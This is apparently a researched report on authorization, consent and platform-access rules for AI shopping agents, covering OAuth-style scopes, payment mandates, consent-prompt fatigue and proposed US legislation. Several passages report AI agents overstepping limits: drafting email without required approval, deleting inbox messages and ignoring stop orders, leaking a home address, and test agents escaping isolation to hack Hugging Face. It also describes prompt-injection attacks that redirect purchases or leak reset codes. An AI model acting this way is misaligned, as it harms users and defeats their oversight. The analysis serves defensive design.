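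Few users would write access rules themselves, so South and colleagues propose letting an AI model draft them. In their example, a user allows an agent to work in the projectAlpha folders but not in any financial folders. The model turns this instruction into a list of permitted folders and an explicit ban on one named "financials2023". The user corrects the list if necessary and approves it, and ordinary software then enforces it.

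Listing what an agent may access works for folders because each one is either on the list or not. Tasks are harder to specify, since "draft a financial report" could involve almost anything. South and colleagues therefore propose enforcing limits on the data and tools an agent can use, and treating plain-language descriptions of the task as guidance.

The translation is the weak point. A user might overlook an error in a long list, and a list can become wrong when new folders are added. Planted text could also trick the model into drafting a broader rule than the user wanted. Separating the translation from the agent's ordinary work makes such an attack less likely, but someone still has to read the drafted rules.

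### Standards in late 2026

The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. Its *Authorization* rules (July 2026) build on a draft update of OAuth. Each token must be for a specific server, and other servers must reject it. An agent should request only the scopes it needs. If it later attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should identify the missing scopes, and the agent can ask the user for a broader token.

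*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) reports that this revision of the protocol mostly clarifies how to apply established authorization concepts to agents and adds no fundamentally new ones. The protocol therefore keeps OAuth's main limitation, which is that whoever controls the server decides which scopes a user can grant.

Authorization is also optional in the protocol, and several of its rules can leave agents with more power than they need:

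- If a server doesn't specify the scopes for a request, the agent asks for every scope on the server's published list. That list is supposed to contain only the basics, but a careless developer could put everything on it.
- An agent that asks for more access should also request the scopes it requested earlier. This stops long tasks from breaking halfway, but an agent that needed to edit one file last week may still be able to edit files today.
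- Tools that run on the user's own computer and communicate with the agent directly shouldn't follow these rules at all. They take their credentials from the computer, which may hold a key with full access to an account.

Methods for identifying agents have developed separately from methods for expressing permission. OpenAI signs requests from its cloud browser with a secret key, and websites can use a matching public key to confirm where the requests came from. This is much stronger evidence than a name in the browser label, which any program can copy. South and colleagues consider such labels insufficient for that reason, but Amazon's Conditions of Use require only that an agent give its name in every request. The signature identifies the company whose software sent the request, but it doesn't prove who the user is or what they allowed.

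In September 2026, Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in standards, still described it as an open question who is really behind an agent's transaction and how anyone could confirm it. His article, *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (World Economic Forum, 2026), calls for the kind of standards the alliance produces, so it isn't a neutral assessment. But his point is consistent with the gap between identifying an agent's provider and proving what its user wanted.

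Payment companies have gone further in recording what the user wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, uses signed records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying, and a linked Payment Mandate covers paying for it. Both can serve as evidence if someone disputes the purchase. PayPal describes a version that used different names, in which the shop signs the cart to guarantee that it will fulfill the order, and the user signs to approve it.

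That procedure suits a user who is present and can see the cart. A user who is away can't approve the exact product, so they must sign limits in advance. The mandate proves that the user agreed to those limits, but not that the agent chose well within them.

AP2 had moved to the FIDO Alliance by May 2026, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, an unofficial website about the protocol. Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's group on payments. Google and OpenAI are among the chairs of another group on how agents prove their identity, and Amazon is a vice-chair.

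In *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), PYMNTS expected no single protocol to win and advised merchants not to wait for one. In September, McConvey (2026) reported in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies were working to make their systems compatible. Until they succeed, a user's signed limits may work in one shop but not in another.

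### The toaster order as a permission

Suppose a shop has created a type of permission for purchases by AI agents. The toaster order might look like this:

| Limit | The user's permission | What the shop can check |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | This shop only | Whether the permission names it |
| Item type | Toaster | The product's category in its catalog |
| Price cap | Under $100, including tax and delivery | The total at checkout |
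| Number of purchases | One | Whether it has already accepted an order under this permission |
| Expiry | Midnight tonight | The time of the order |

Writing an instruction as a technical permission requires settling details that the instruction left open. A user who says "under $100" probably hasn't thought about delivery. If the model that drafts the permission leaves delivery out of the cap, the user could pay $110 for a $98 toaster.

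With these limits, the shop can stop an agent that orders two toasters, spends $150 or returns the next day to buy another. If the permission covered several shops, counting purchases would be harder, because one shop wouldn't know that another had already sold the user a toaster. A bank or payment service that handled every order could keep count for the shops.

The user also asked for at least 1,000 reviews and a rating of 4.7 or higher. The shop has both figures and could check them, but it has little reason to build a feature that blocks its own sales. It is even less likely to check whether the slots are wide enough for bagels. Some sellers list the slot width and others show only a photo, so the agent has to read the descriptions and judge. The user also told the agent to buy only if one model is clearly the best, and left that judgment to the agent.

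A shop that sees a price cap also learns how much the user is willing to spend. If it knows an agent can pay up to $100, it may show the agent more toasters priced at $99. The user could avoid this by having the bank enforce the cap and the shop check only the item. South and colleagues discuss a type of credential that makes this possible by letting its holder show each recipient only some of its contents.

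### The coffee machine again

In case 4, planted text leads the agent to order a $400 coffee machine. With the permission in the table, the shop's computer rejects the order because the item is in the wrong category and over the price cap, so the user has no contract to escape or payment to dispute. The limit works even if the text has fooled the model, because the check runs on ordinary software that never reads the text.

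A purchase limit in a token works only if the agent has no other way to buy. An agent that also works in the user's signed-in browser can put a coffee machine in the ordinary cart, where nobody checks the token's permission. To enforce the limit, a provider has to keep its agent out of that session, at least for purchases.

If the shop received the permission and accepted the order anyway, the user would have a much better legal position than in the original case. Unlike the singers in the Edison case, this shop could see the limit, so it could hardly claim it reasonably believed the user wanted a $400 machine. South and colleagues also compare such credentials to the security procedures in UETA, which might let the user cancel if the shop had agreed to check the permission and didn't.

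The bank's position is less clear. With a payment mandate, a consumer could tell the bank about the $100 limit before it paid, which the mother in the helmet example couldn't do. But the test under Regulation E is whether the consumer has told the bank that permission is withdrawn. Setting a limit isn't obviously the same as withdrawing permission, and the regulation doesn't mention mandates.

An attacker who knows about the permission can tailor the planted text to it, for example by recommending a poorly made $95 toaster with narrow slots, which passes every check in the table. The user would lose at most $95 instead of $400. But the purchase would be harder to challenge because it matches a permission the user signed, so precise limits also protect sellers when an order falls within them.

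### Valid authority, wrong instructions

In the confused-deputy problem, a program with valid authority is led to use it for someone else. The programmer Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns written code into software that can run. The compiler could write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. A customer who had no permission to change the billing file told the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the records.

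The computer had checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the folder, but not whose request the compiler was carrying out. Scopes have the same weakness. A shop can confirm that the agent may buy a toaster under $100, but can't tell that the choice of toaster came from a stranger's review.

For a conventional program like the compiler, engineers can require each request to carry the authority of the person who made it. This is harder with an AI agent, because the user's instructions and the text of web pages reach the model together. The model has to work out which words are instructions from its user, and prompt injection succeeds when it gets this wrong.

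Permissions that look safe separately can be dangerous together. In OpenAI's example, an agent tricked into leaking a password reset code needs only permission to read email and permission to use websites, and it never exceeds either. A user who checks each permission separately could miss this risk, so the consent screen for the email account would have to reflect what else the agent can do, which the email company usually doesn't know.

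The confused deputy can also be a server between the agent and the platform. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance describes this risk for proxy servers, which connect AI applications to another company's service. A proxy may use a single registration with that service for all applications. If the service has a record that the user already approved the proxy, it may skip the consent screen, and an attacker's application can exploit this to gain access under the earlier approval. To prevent this, the proxy must get the user's consent for each new application before passing on its request.

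## What user consent covers and when to ask for it

If an AI agent asks to place an order and the user clicks "allow", the click is good evidence that the user wanted the order only if the user read the request, the request described the order accurately, and the agent then placed that same order. A click can bind a shopper to terms they never read, but actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants. A provider that knows its users click without reading has less reason to believe they want what they approved.

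Providers can ask for consent in four main ways, and many products combine them. The table shows how each works for a user who wants a toaster for under $100.

| Design | What the user sees | What the provider can record | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One broad grant at the start | "This agent can view your orders and make purchases" | That the user allowed purchases in general | The user decides before knowing what the agent will do |
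| A question before each action | A prompt for every step, from the first search to the payment | A separate answer for each step | The user stops reading |
| Questions only for acts that are costly or hard to undo | A prompt before the payment | An answer about the payment, but none about earlier steps | The software misjudges which steps matter |
| A standing policy | A form for setting rules, such as a spending limit | The rule, and each decision the software made under it | The rule doesn't settle the case, or the software misapplies it |

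### One grant at the start

Early Android phones asked for permission once, before an app was installed. The user saw a list of everything the app wanted to access and could accept the whole list or cancel. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory group didn't know the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered three questions about what specific permissions allowed.

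The screens did help some people. One in five of the laboratory participants could describe canceling an installation because of the permissions. But a provider couldn't tell these users from the rest from the click alone.

Deciding on permissions in advance is even harder with AI agents. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that an app's developer listed its permissions before anyone installed it, whereas an agent works out what it needs during the task. Someone who connects an email account so that an agent can find a toaster receipt can't foresee which other messages the agent will open.

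### A question before each action

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked before running commands or changing files. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The figure had risen to 97% by August 2026, when the company published *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Users weren't necessarily careless, since most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands.

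An experiment in the August article is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task. Partway through, the software swapped the text of one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic published the result to justify replacing the prompts. Still, one would expect this decline if people tire of answering.

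Experience seems to have a similar effect. New Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and people grant it more freedom as they gain experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Some of this trust may be justified. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions on permissions, about 48% said they read requests carefully, 21% approved them by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. The true figures may well be worse, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

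Even a careful user can't judge whether to approve an action if the prompt doesn't say what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

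People are more willing to refuse a request they understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, though some probably do so because they want a better plan, without having noticed any danger. A shopper would learn more from a plan to "compare toasters in this shop and buy one for under $100" than from a dozen prompts about individual pages.

### Questions only for acts that matter

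A provider can ask the user only before acts that would do serious damage or be hard to reverse. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version of this approach in which software blocks forbidden acts, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to the user. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that an agent should pause before a consequential act and resume only after an explicit decision that the system records.

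Practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they already do something close to this. About 77% look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain greater privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. More than half would never give an agent access to email or other personal information, so many people would want to be asked before an agent even reads something.

It also matters when an agent asks questions. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised error-prone agents and corrected their mistakes. About 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end, and the checkpoints cut completion time by about 14%. But the researchers placed the checkpoints to catch errors and save time, and those may not be the best moments to ask about money or privacy.

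The design fails when steps that look harmless lead to a harmful result. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the action a user is judging may not contain the information they need. Suppose an agent changes the default delivery address to a stranger's and then asks the user to approve a $90 toaster. If the prompt shows only the product and price, the user would approve the order without knowing where it will be sent.

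### A policy that software applies

Rules set in advance could spare users from answering the same question repeatedly. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

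One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions an AI model had flagged, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

The group with rules did worst, blocking about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that answered every prompt and 54% in the group with automated review. The difference between rules and automated review could be due to chance. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they tended to say yes when asked. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, including some they had said beforehand that the assistant should never take.

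The study was a short simulation with no real money at stake, and it doesn't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them. All three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a provider can't use that feeling as evidence that its consent system works.

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, has an AI model check each risky action against what the user said. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the testers. An earlier version let through 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly classified the action as dangerous but treated something the user had said as permission for it. A request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, isn't permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

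Software could also predict whether a user would consent. Wu and colleagues asked 203 people which data a future assistant could share for tasks such as travel and banking, then built a model to predict their answers. It was right 85.1% of the time overall, 94.4% when limited to high-confidence predictions, and 66.9% without data on a person's earlier choices. They found that people's choices were fairly consistent within an area of life. *PrivacySIM* (2026), which uses the same data, emphasizes how much those choices vary, since someone may share their location with one app and refuse it to another.

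People sometimes make choices they wouldn't make if they understood the request, so predicting their choices more accurately wouldn't fully solve the problem. Participants who wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data agreed to share it 78.2% of the time, and a model that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat that mistake. A prediction may be enough for something incidental to the user's request, such as choosing standard delivery, but it is weak evidence that the user wanted a separate purchase.

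### Purchases, messages and logins in current products

OpenAI's cloud browser prompts the user for consent only before purchases and other steps with serious consequences. Its sign-in form hides the password from the AI model but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it is signed in.

In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five products from OpenAI and Anthropic for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting. Its agent mode, since withdrawn, worked in a remote browser. It had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. What ChatGPT asked users to approve in the same inbox therefore depended on how it accessed that inbox.

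Anthropic's Claude chatbot let users mark a tool as "Needs approval". With that setting on, Claude once created an email draft without asking and, when questioned, replied that it had inferred permission from the request. The user could delete the draft but couldn't have taken back a sent message. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans, so automated checks will replace many of the questions Claude asked users.

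An agent can also reveal information in messages, which asking the user to approve purchases would not prevent. Michael and Roesner cite a September 2026 report in The Guardian that Meta's assistant Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which led a buyer to go to the house.

Telling an agent to ask first is not a reliable safeguard. In a case Yan describes, an AI safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her instructions to stop. A confirmation protects the user only if separate software blocks the action until the user answers.

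### Instructions from strangers

A user who lets an agent read product reviews has agreed to let it consider the reviewers' opinions, but not follow their instructions. The user in case 4 had let the agent buy something, but knew nothing about the coffee machine or the stranger who planted the text, so the earlier consent can't cover that purchase. A general warning about prompt injection may help the provider argue that the user accepted the risk of loss, but accepting that risk isn't consent to the purchase.

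Attack success rates now vary widely between systems. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 planted-instruction scenarios ten times each on software versions from July 2026. No attack succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Against an OpenAI model, the success rate was about 6% with OpenAI's automated review on and 19% with full access and no review. OpenAI has since updated its review system, and the tests left out the safeguards in both companies' browser extensions. Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true rate could be a few in a thousand, and a popular web page could reach far more than 720 agents.

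A confirmation prompt can stop an attack that gets past the model, provided the attacker can't influence the prompt's wording. The Singapore Consensus reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. For a purchase, the software should therefore build the prompt from the shop's checkout data and show the item, the total and the delivery address. If any of these changes after the user approves, the software should cancel the approval.

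The wording also affects who has the better legal case. If the screen shows "coffee machine, $400" and the user clicks "allow", the shop has strong evidence that the user accepted the order. The click gives the shop very little evidence if the agent wrote "confirm your kitchen order" instead.

### Designing consent to fit the law

Since a legal agent's authority depends on what the principal asked for, a consent screen should state the task as well as the access. Unlike "make purchases", "Buy one toaster from this shop today, for under $100 including delivery" gives a court something to compare with the order. *Authorization use cases* (2026), a draft circulated through the internet standards body IETF, includes permission with task context, spending limits set by the user and consent to a specific action. Salerno and colleagues also recommend distinguishing what an agent may technically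 do from what its user intended, and a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. For example, a user who rejects a coffee machine shouldn't receive the same offer from another seller.

Permission should end when the task does, and a user who withdraws it early should be able to stop everything at once. This is hard because a single task can leave behind an access token, a refresh token, a signed-in cloud browser, a saved card and other agents still running. In Michael and Roesner's tests, old sessions of Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, kept their access to folders, and they found no way to withdraw it within the app. Only six of the 21 research proposals they reviewed clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

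A good "stop" button would end the agent's sign-ins, cancel its tokens, notify any other agents involved and show the user what it couldn't reach. It should also help the user notify the bank, since stopping the software may not end the user's liability for later payments under Regulation E.

The provider's record should separate what the user said from what the agent inferred. If a user asked an agent to buy a toaster within a price limit and above a minimum rating, the record would list those two requirements as the user's words. It would list the delivery address, the choice of seller and the conclusion that one model was clearly the best as the agent's inferences. If the record grouped all of these as "user preferences", a court might later mistake an inference for an instruction.

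Anthropic makes a similar separation in auto mode. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's own explanations, which could lead it to conclude that the user had agreed. In Anthropic's example, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest matching name, though the user didn't specify which job to cancel. The problem gets worse when one agent assigns work to another, because the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if a user had written it. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the first agent hands it over.

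Such records would help answer an objection to the errand test, that only the provider can see what the user asked for. The user should get a copy, so that the company whose conduct may be in dispute doesn't hold the only evidence. But detailed records create a privacy risk, and a provider shouldn't keep every screenshot just to prove that a user asked for a routine purchase.

The consent screen should include a separate notice that the agent will see what other people wrote, and it should name the company that will receive their data. Notifying everyone who has written to the user would be impractical, but in a live chat or call the agent can notify the other person at the start, before they say anything private.

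### Why more prompts can mean less consent

Each unnecessary consent request uses up some of the attention users need for important ones, so adding more consent screens could lead users to think less about what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends five hundred. The second looks safer, but a dangerous request is more likely to get through because the reviewer has stopped paying attention.

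The testers' results support this objection, but it doesn't follow that software should make every decision. Anthropic's model was much better than people at spotting dangerous commands, which are dangerous whoever runs them. Whether a $95 toaster is worth the money depends on the user's tastes and finances, which often only the user knows. Providers should ask users only about decisions like that, and use fixed limits and automated checks to catch attacks and technical errors.

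For acts that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Providers could also check whether people still read the remaining prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether users notice. A provider could similarly show users a fake prompt to buy a $400 coffee machine, though doing this often would annoy them and add to the fatigue it was meant to measure. If many users approved the fake order, the same click would be weak evidence that someone wanted a real one.

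In case 1, the instruction already covers the purchase, so asking again at checkout would add little. If no model were clearly the best, the agent should ask. The coffee machine in case 4 breaks a limit the user has already set, so the software should block it and explain why, without offering an "allow" button that a tired user might click.

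## Proposals for a single rule on delegated account access

A platform may refuse to let an AI agent into a user's account even if the user has clearly consented, and existing laws differ on whether that refusal overrides the user's consent. A single rule could settle this by giving platforms a veto or by giving users a right to delegate access. A compromise would let platforms refuse only the agents that don't meet set conditions.

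### The case for a platform veto

A platform knows its own systems best and sees attacks on them first. A veto lets it block a dangerous AI agent within minutes, without first proving the danger to anyone. The rule also takes little administration, because nobody has to test or register AI agents. Customers who dislike the platform's decision can switch to another platform.

A duty to admit AI agents would give platforms another point of access to secure. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists this among the open problems with a US Senate bill that would create such a duty. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is a good reason to let platforms cut off an AI agent quickly, though it is poor evidence about shopping agents because the escaped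 agents weren't acting for any account holder.

US competition law mostly supports the veto. In Verizon v. Trinko (2004), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that Verizon had broken antitrust law by failing to share its telephone network properly with rivals. A telecommunications statute required the sharing, but the Court held that antitrust law imposes no general duty to help competitors. No comparable statute requires shops to admit AI agents. The main exception comes from a 1985 case about a ski company that stopped offering a joint lift ticket with a smaller rival. That exception fits Amazon's dispute with Perplexity badly, because Amazon was already asking Perplexity to keep its agents out in 2024.

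Pattison and colleagues accept that Trinko makes ordinary antitrust suits unpromising, but they see more hope in suits over redesigns that serve only to exclude rivals. C.R. Bard lost such a case in 1998 over a biopsy gun that no longer accepted competitors' needles, and Keurig faces similar claims over coffee machines that reject other companies' pods. A platform that rearranged its pages only to confuse AI agents might be vulnerable to the same argument. But if the change also reduced fraud, the platform would have an independent reason for it.

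The main objection to a veto is that the platform can use it without giving a reason. Amazon has its own AI shopping agents, and a ban on competing agents protects them from competition even if it makes no customer's account safer. Senators Chuck Grassley and Amy Klobuchar reintroduced a broader bill on platform competition in June 2026, and industry again opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026).

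### The case for a user right

The closest historical precedent for a user right is the Carterfone decision of 1968. US telephone companies had stopped customers from attaching other companies' devices to the network, and the Federal Communications Commission ruled that they had to allow it. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, credits such interventions with creating competition and spurring innovation, eventually including the internet. The telephone companies, too, owned the network and worried about damage to it.

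An unconditional right would be simple for users, who could choose any AI agent without waiting for an official to approve it. It would also help small developers who can't afford certification. Platforms could still pursue fraud and other crimes under existing law. However, they would have to admit agents with poor safety records, and other people whose data is in the account would share the risk without having chosen the agent.

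Pattison and colleagues propose a delegation principle that would normally give users the right to send an authenticated AI agent to any service they may use themselves. They compare the agent to someone who makes medical decisions for a patient who can't, because blocking that person also blocks the patient's choice. The comparison is strongest for a disabled user who can't easily operate a shop's pages, and weaker for most shoppers, who could still buy the product themselves.

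Their transparency principle would require platforms to disclose which AI agents they block and why, and agents to identify themselves and the people they act for. On pages that people can visit anonymously, an agent would only have to show that someone had authorized it. Comet's agent would have violated the principle because it presented itself as ordinary Chrome.

The third principle, proportional restriction, requires a platform to point to a concrete risk before it restricts AI agents. The evidence could be past incidents or safety tests that reveal a credible way for harm to occur. The restriction must also advance its aim, be the mildest measure that would achieve it, and have benefits at least as great as its drawbacks. For example, if AI agents load pages so quickly that a shop's website slows down, a ban would solve the problem, but the principle would not allow it if limiting how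 fast agents load pages would work as well.

For Pattison and colleagues, legitimate grounds for a restriction include server costs, fraud, safety, third parties' privacy and conduct that would be illegal if the user did it. They would also let some places, such as support groups, stay human-only. They reject restrictions that lock in users' data, protect the platform from competition or are based on speculation.

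### Replies on load, advertising and security

Pattison and colleagues accept that heavy traffic can justify limits based on cost, but most of that traffic comes from programs that collect AI training data, which their principles wouldn't protect. By one estimate they cite, such programs produced up to 32 times as much traffic as user-directed agents at their peak in 2025. A platform could also block a shopping agent it caught collecting training data as well, though current identification standards wouldn't help much in detecting this.

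Pattison and colleagues argue that people can lawfully use ad blockers, so the loss of advertising revenue may not justify a ban on AI agents. But websites are generally free to refuse visitors who use ad blockers, and many do. The comparison therefore supports a user's freedom to use an AI agent more than a platform's duty to admit one. Pattison and colleagues also expect new sources of income, such as small payments that agents negotiate for individual articles. Those could help publishers, but a shop that sells advertising space on its site would need another way to replace its advertising revenue.

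They respond to security concerns by defending only authenticated agents that work within a limited scope and owe duties to their users. They admit that problems such as prompt injection won't be easy to solve. Under their principles, a shop could probably refuse an AI agent that kept failing prompt injection tests, but it couldn't refuse every agent just because one had failed.

Someone would have to decide whether a restriction was proportionate. Pattison and colleagues don't think the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, could create a general right of access by rule, since courts have recently struck down major FTC rules. The agency could act against a platform that misled its customers by secretly degrading their AI agents. They look to legislation for anything broader and consider transparency requirements the most achievable.

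### Is an AI agent like a friend with the password?

Pattison and colleagues distinguish an AI agent from a friend who borrows an account because only the friend might otherwise have paid for access. This reason applies to a friend who borrows a password to watch films, but not to one who orders a toaster for the account holder, since the shop loses no money.

Whether access is permitted depends on whose purpose it serves, as in Kerr's test for borrowed passwords. An AI agent that buys what its user asked for resembles a friend who borrows the user's password to order a toaster for them. Acting for the user is a good reason to protect the agent, but it applies equally to a human helper.

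The claim that the platform loses no customer is also doubtful for some services. Pattison and colleagues point out that AI companies already pay publishers for access to their articles. These companies are potential customers, and they might pay less if they could read the same articles through their users' subscriptions. Subscription prices also reflect how much one person is likely to read, and an AI agent could read an entire archive overnight. This is less of a problem for shops, which charge for each item they sell.

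### How control affects investment

Zhang and Xu use an economic model to compare platform control, user control and certification. They propose a delegation right that covers only what the user can already do in the account, so it doesn't extend to scraping or getting around security systems. The user can revoke the delegation and remains the account holder.

In the model, a user, an agent provider and a platform each invest before they bargain. The user sets up preferences and learns to supervise the AI agent. The provider makes the agent work well on this platform and comply with its limits. The platform spends money on sign-in systems, fraud prevention and reliable servers. Each investment makes the others more valuable, but the parties can't write a contract that covers everything in advance.

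Delegated shopping also creates risks, such as fraud and leaked data, and some of the cost falls on the platform and third parties (an externality). In the model, the expected cost of these risks is K = ρ₀ / (1 + ρ₁i), where i is the provider's investment, ρ₀ is the expected cost with no investment, and ρ₁ measures how effectively investment reduces it.

The parties divide the value they create according to the Shapley value. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the deal, taken over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. A party gets more if it can create value with just one of the others.

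In an invented example, the user, the provider and the platform can create $12 of value together. The user and the platform can create $6 without the provider, through ordinary shopping, and the provider and the platform can create $3 without the user's investment. Without the platform, the user and the provider can create nothing under platform control and $3 under user control.

| Rule | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
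|---|---|---|---|
| Platform control | $4.00 | $2.50 | $5.50 |
| User control | $4.50 | $3.00 | $4.50 |

The platform gets an extra dollar under platform control because it can threaten to block the agent after the user and the provider have invested. Economists call this hold-up. If the user and the provider expect it, they invest less, and delegated shopping becomes less useful.

User control reduces hold-up, but the provider spends less on making its agent safer than would be best for everyone. It bears the full cost of that work and, under this bargaining rule, receives only a third of the benefit.

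Zhang and Xu present this as a weakness of user control, but in their basic model the provider receives the same third under platform control. User control also encourages the provider to invest more, which slightly lowers expected risk. They had to add assumptions to give platform control a safety advantage. In a separate simulation, they raised the baseline risk and assumed that providers under user control put only 15% of their investment into security. Platform control then produced the better result in about 46% of the combinations they compared.

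A veto may also do more harm than it does in the model. The model's three parties always reach a deal, so control affects only how much they invest and how they share the value, whereas the platform in case 2 refuses to deal.

### The certification threshold

Under what Zhang and Xu call certified delegation, a certifier sets a maximum acceptable risk, K̄. If an AI agent stays within it, the platform can't refuse the agent merely because it is automated. Otherwise, the platform keeps its veto. Rearranging the risk formula gives the minimum the provider has to invest:

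i ≥ (ρ₀ / K̄ − 1) / ρ₁

In the main simulation, ρ₀ is 0.15, ρ₁ is 2 and the best value of K̄ is 0.0305, so the provider must invest at least 1.96. It would invest 1.01 under platform control and 1.08 under user control. Compared with ideal investment by all three parties, platform control loses 19.5% of the possible welfare, user control loses 17.5%, and certification loses 9.5%.

Zhang and Xu chose the inputs to these simulations to show how the model works, so the results are not estimates of what would happen at Amazon or any other platform. Some reported results don't match the printed formula. At an investment of 1.96, the formula gives an expected risk cost of 0.0305, but the results table lists 0.020.

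In the model, the gain from certification comes mainly from more capable agents. The model treats spending on capability and spending on safety as a single investment, so a strict safety standard also produces a more capable agent. In a simulation of a shopping platform, the productive benefit was about 75 times as large as the direct benefit from lower risk. A real provider, however, might pass a safety test without making its agent any better at choosing products.

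The best standard in the main simulation is also stricter than the one the provider would meet voluntarily. Zhang and Xu suggest that subsidies or lower access fees might be needed to make certification worthwhile. Their more reliable result, which held in all 14 variants they tested, is that a veto discourages the provider from investing.

### The AI AGENT Act

On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a draft bill that combines a right to delegate with conditions on AI agents. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. These can include shops, social networks, financial services and AI services, so a large chatbot company might have to admit its competitors' agents.

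Users could appoint an AI agent to shop, manage their posts and change account settings "on the same terms as a user". The platform would have to provide an interface for such agents on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. If the platform's own agent used a better interface, the platform would have to offer competitors an equivalent one. No agent could have more access than its user.

The provider would first have to register with the FTC. Even people who run an AI agent only for themselves would have to register, which could burden hobbyists. The FTC could let providers register by declaring that they comply. It or an approved certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, so an unsafe agent might get access before anyone had checked it.

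Agents would have to follow their users' directions, act with reasonable care, protect user data and keep records that users could see. They couldn't benefit in ways that harm a user or use user data for advertising or profiling. An agent could pass its authority to another company's agent only with the user's specific permission. Providers couldn't use their terms of service to avoid any of these duties, even if the user agreed.

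A platform could refuse an AI agent if:

- its provider had not registered;
- it repeatedly facilitated fraud or malicious activity;
- the user had withdrawn permission; or
- it failed the platform's published privacy and security standards, which would have to be reasonably necessary to address a threat.

A platform that refused an agent under its security standards would have to explain why to the provider and the FTC. The provider would have time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, and the platform could keep the agent out in the meantime. The provider could appeal to the FTC, which could grant access if the refusal was arbitrary or unsupported. Platforms could charge for heavy use in proportion to its cost, complexity and risk. The 2024 rule on bank data similarly let banks refuse access over a specific security risk but not to keep out a competitor.

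Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill doesn't address AI agents that control a user's browser and act as the user. The bill requires platforms to give agents a separate interface, so a provider that kept using the ordinary website would still depend on existing law. The draft also preserves "any other privacy or security provision of Federal law", which a platform could argue includes the CFAA. That argument would be weak against a registered agent using the required interface, because the law would require the platform to give it permission, but stronger against an agent using a browser.

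Goodman doubts that the technology is ready for the bill's duties. Records can show what an AI agent bought, but they can't yet reliably show why. If the agent chose an expensive toaster, it might be hard to tell whether it misread the user's preferences or favored a seller. Goodman also worries about putting the FTC in charge of registration because the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that the president may fire members of independent agencies. A politicized FTC could misuse its power over which AI agents may operate.

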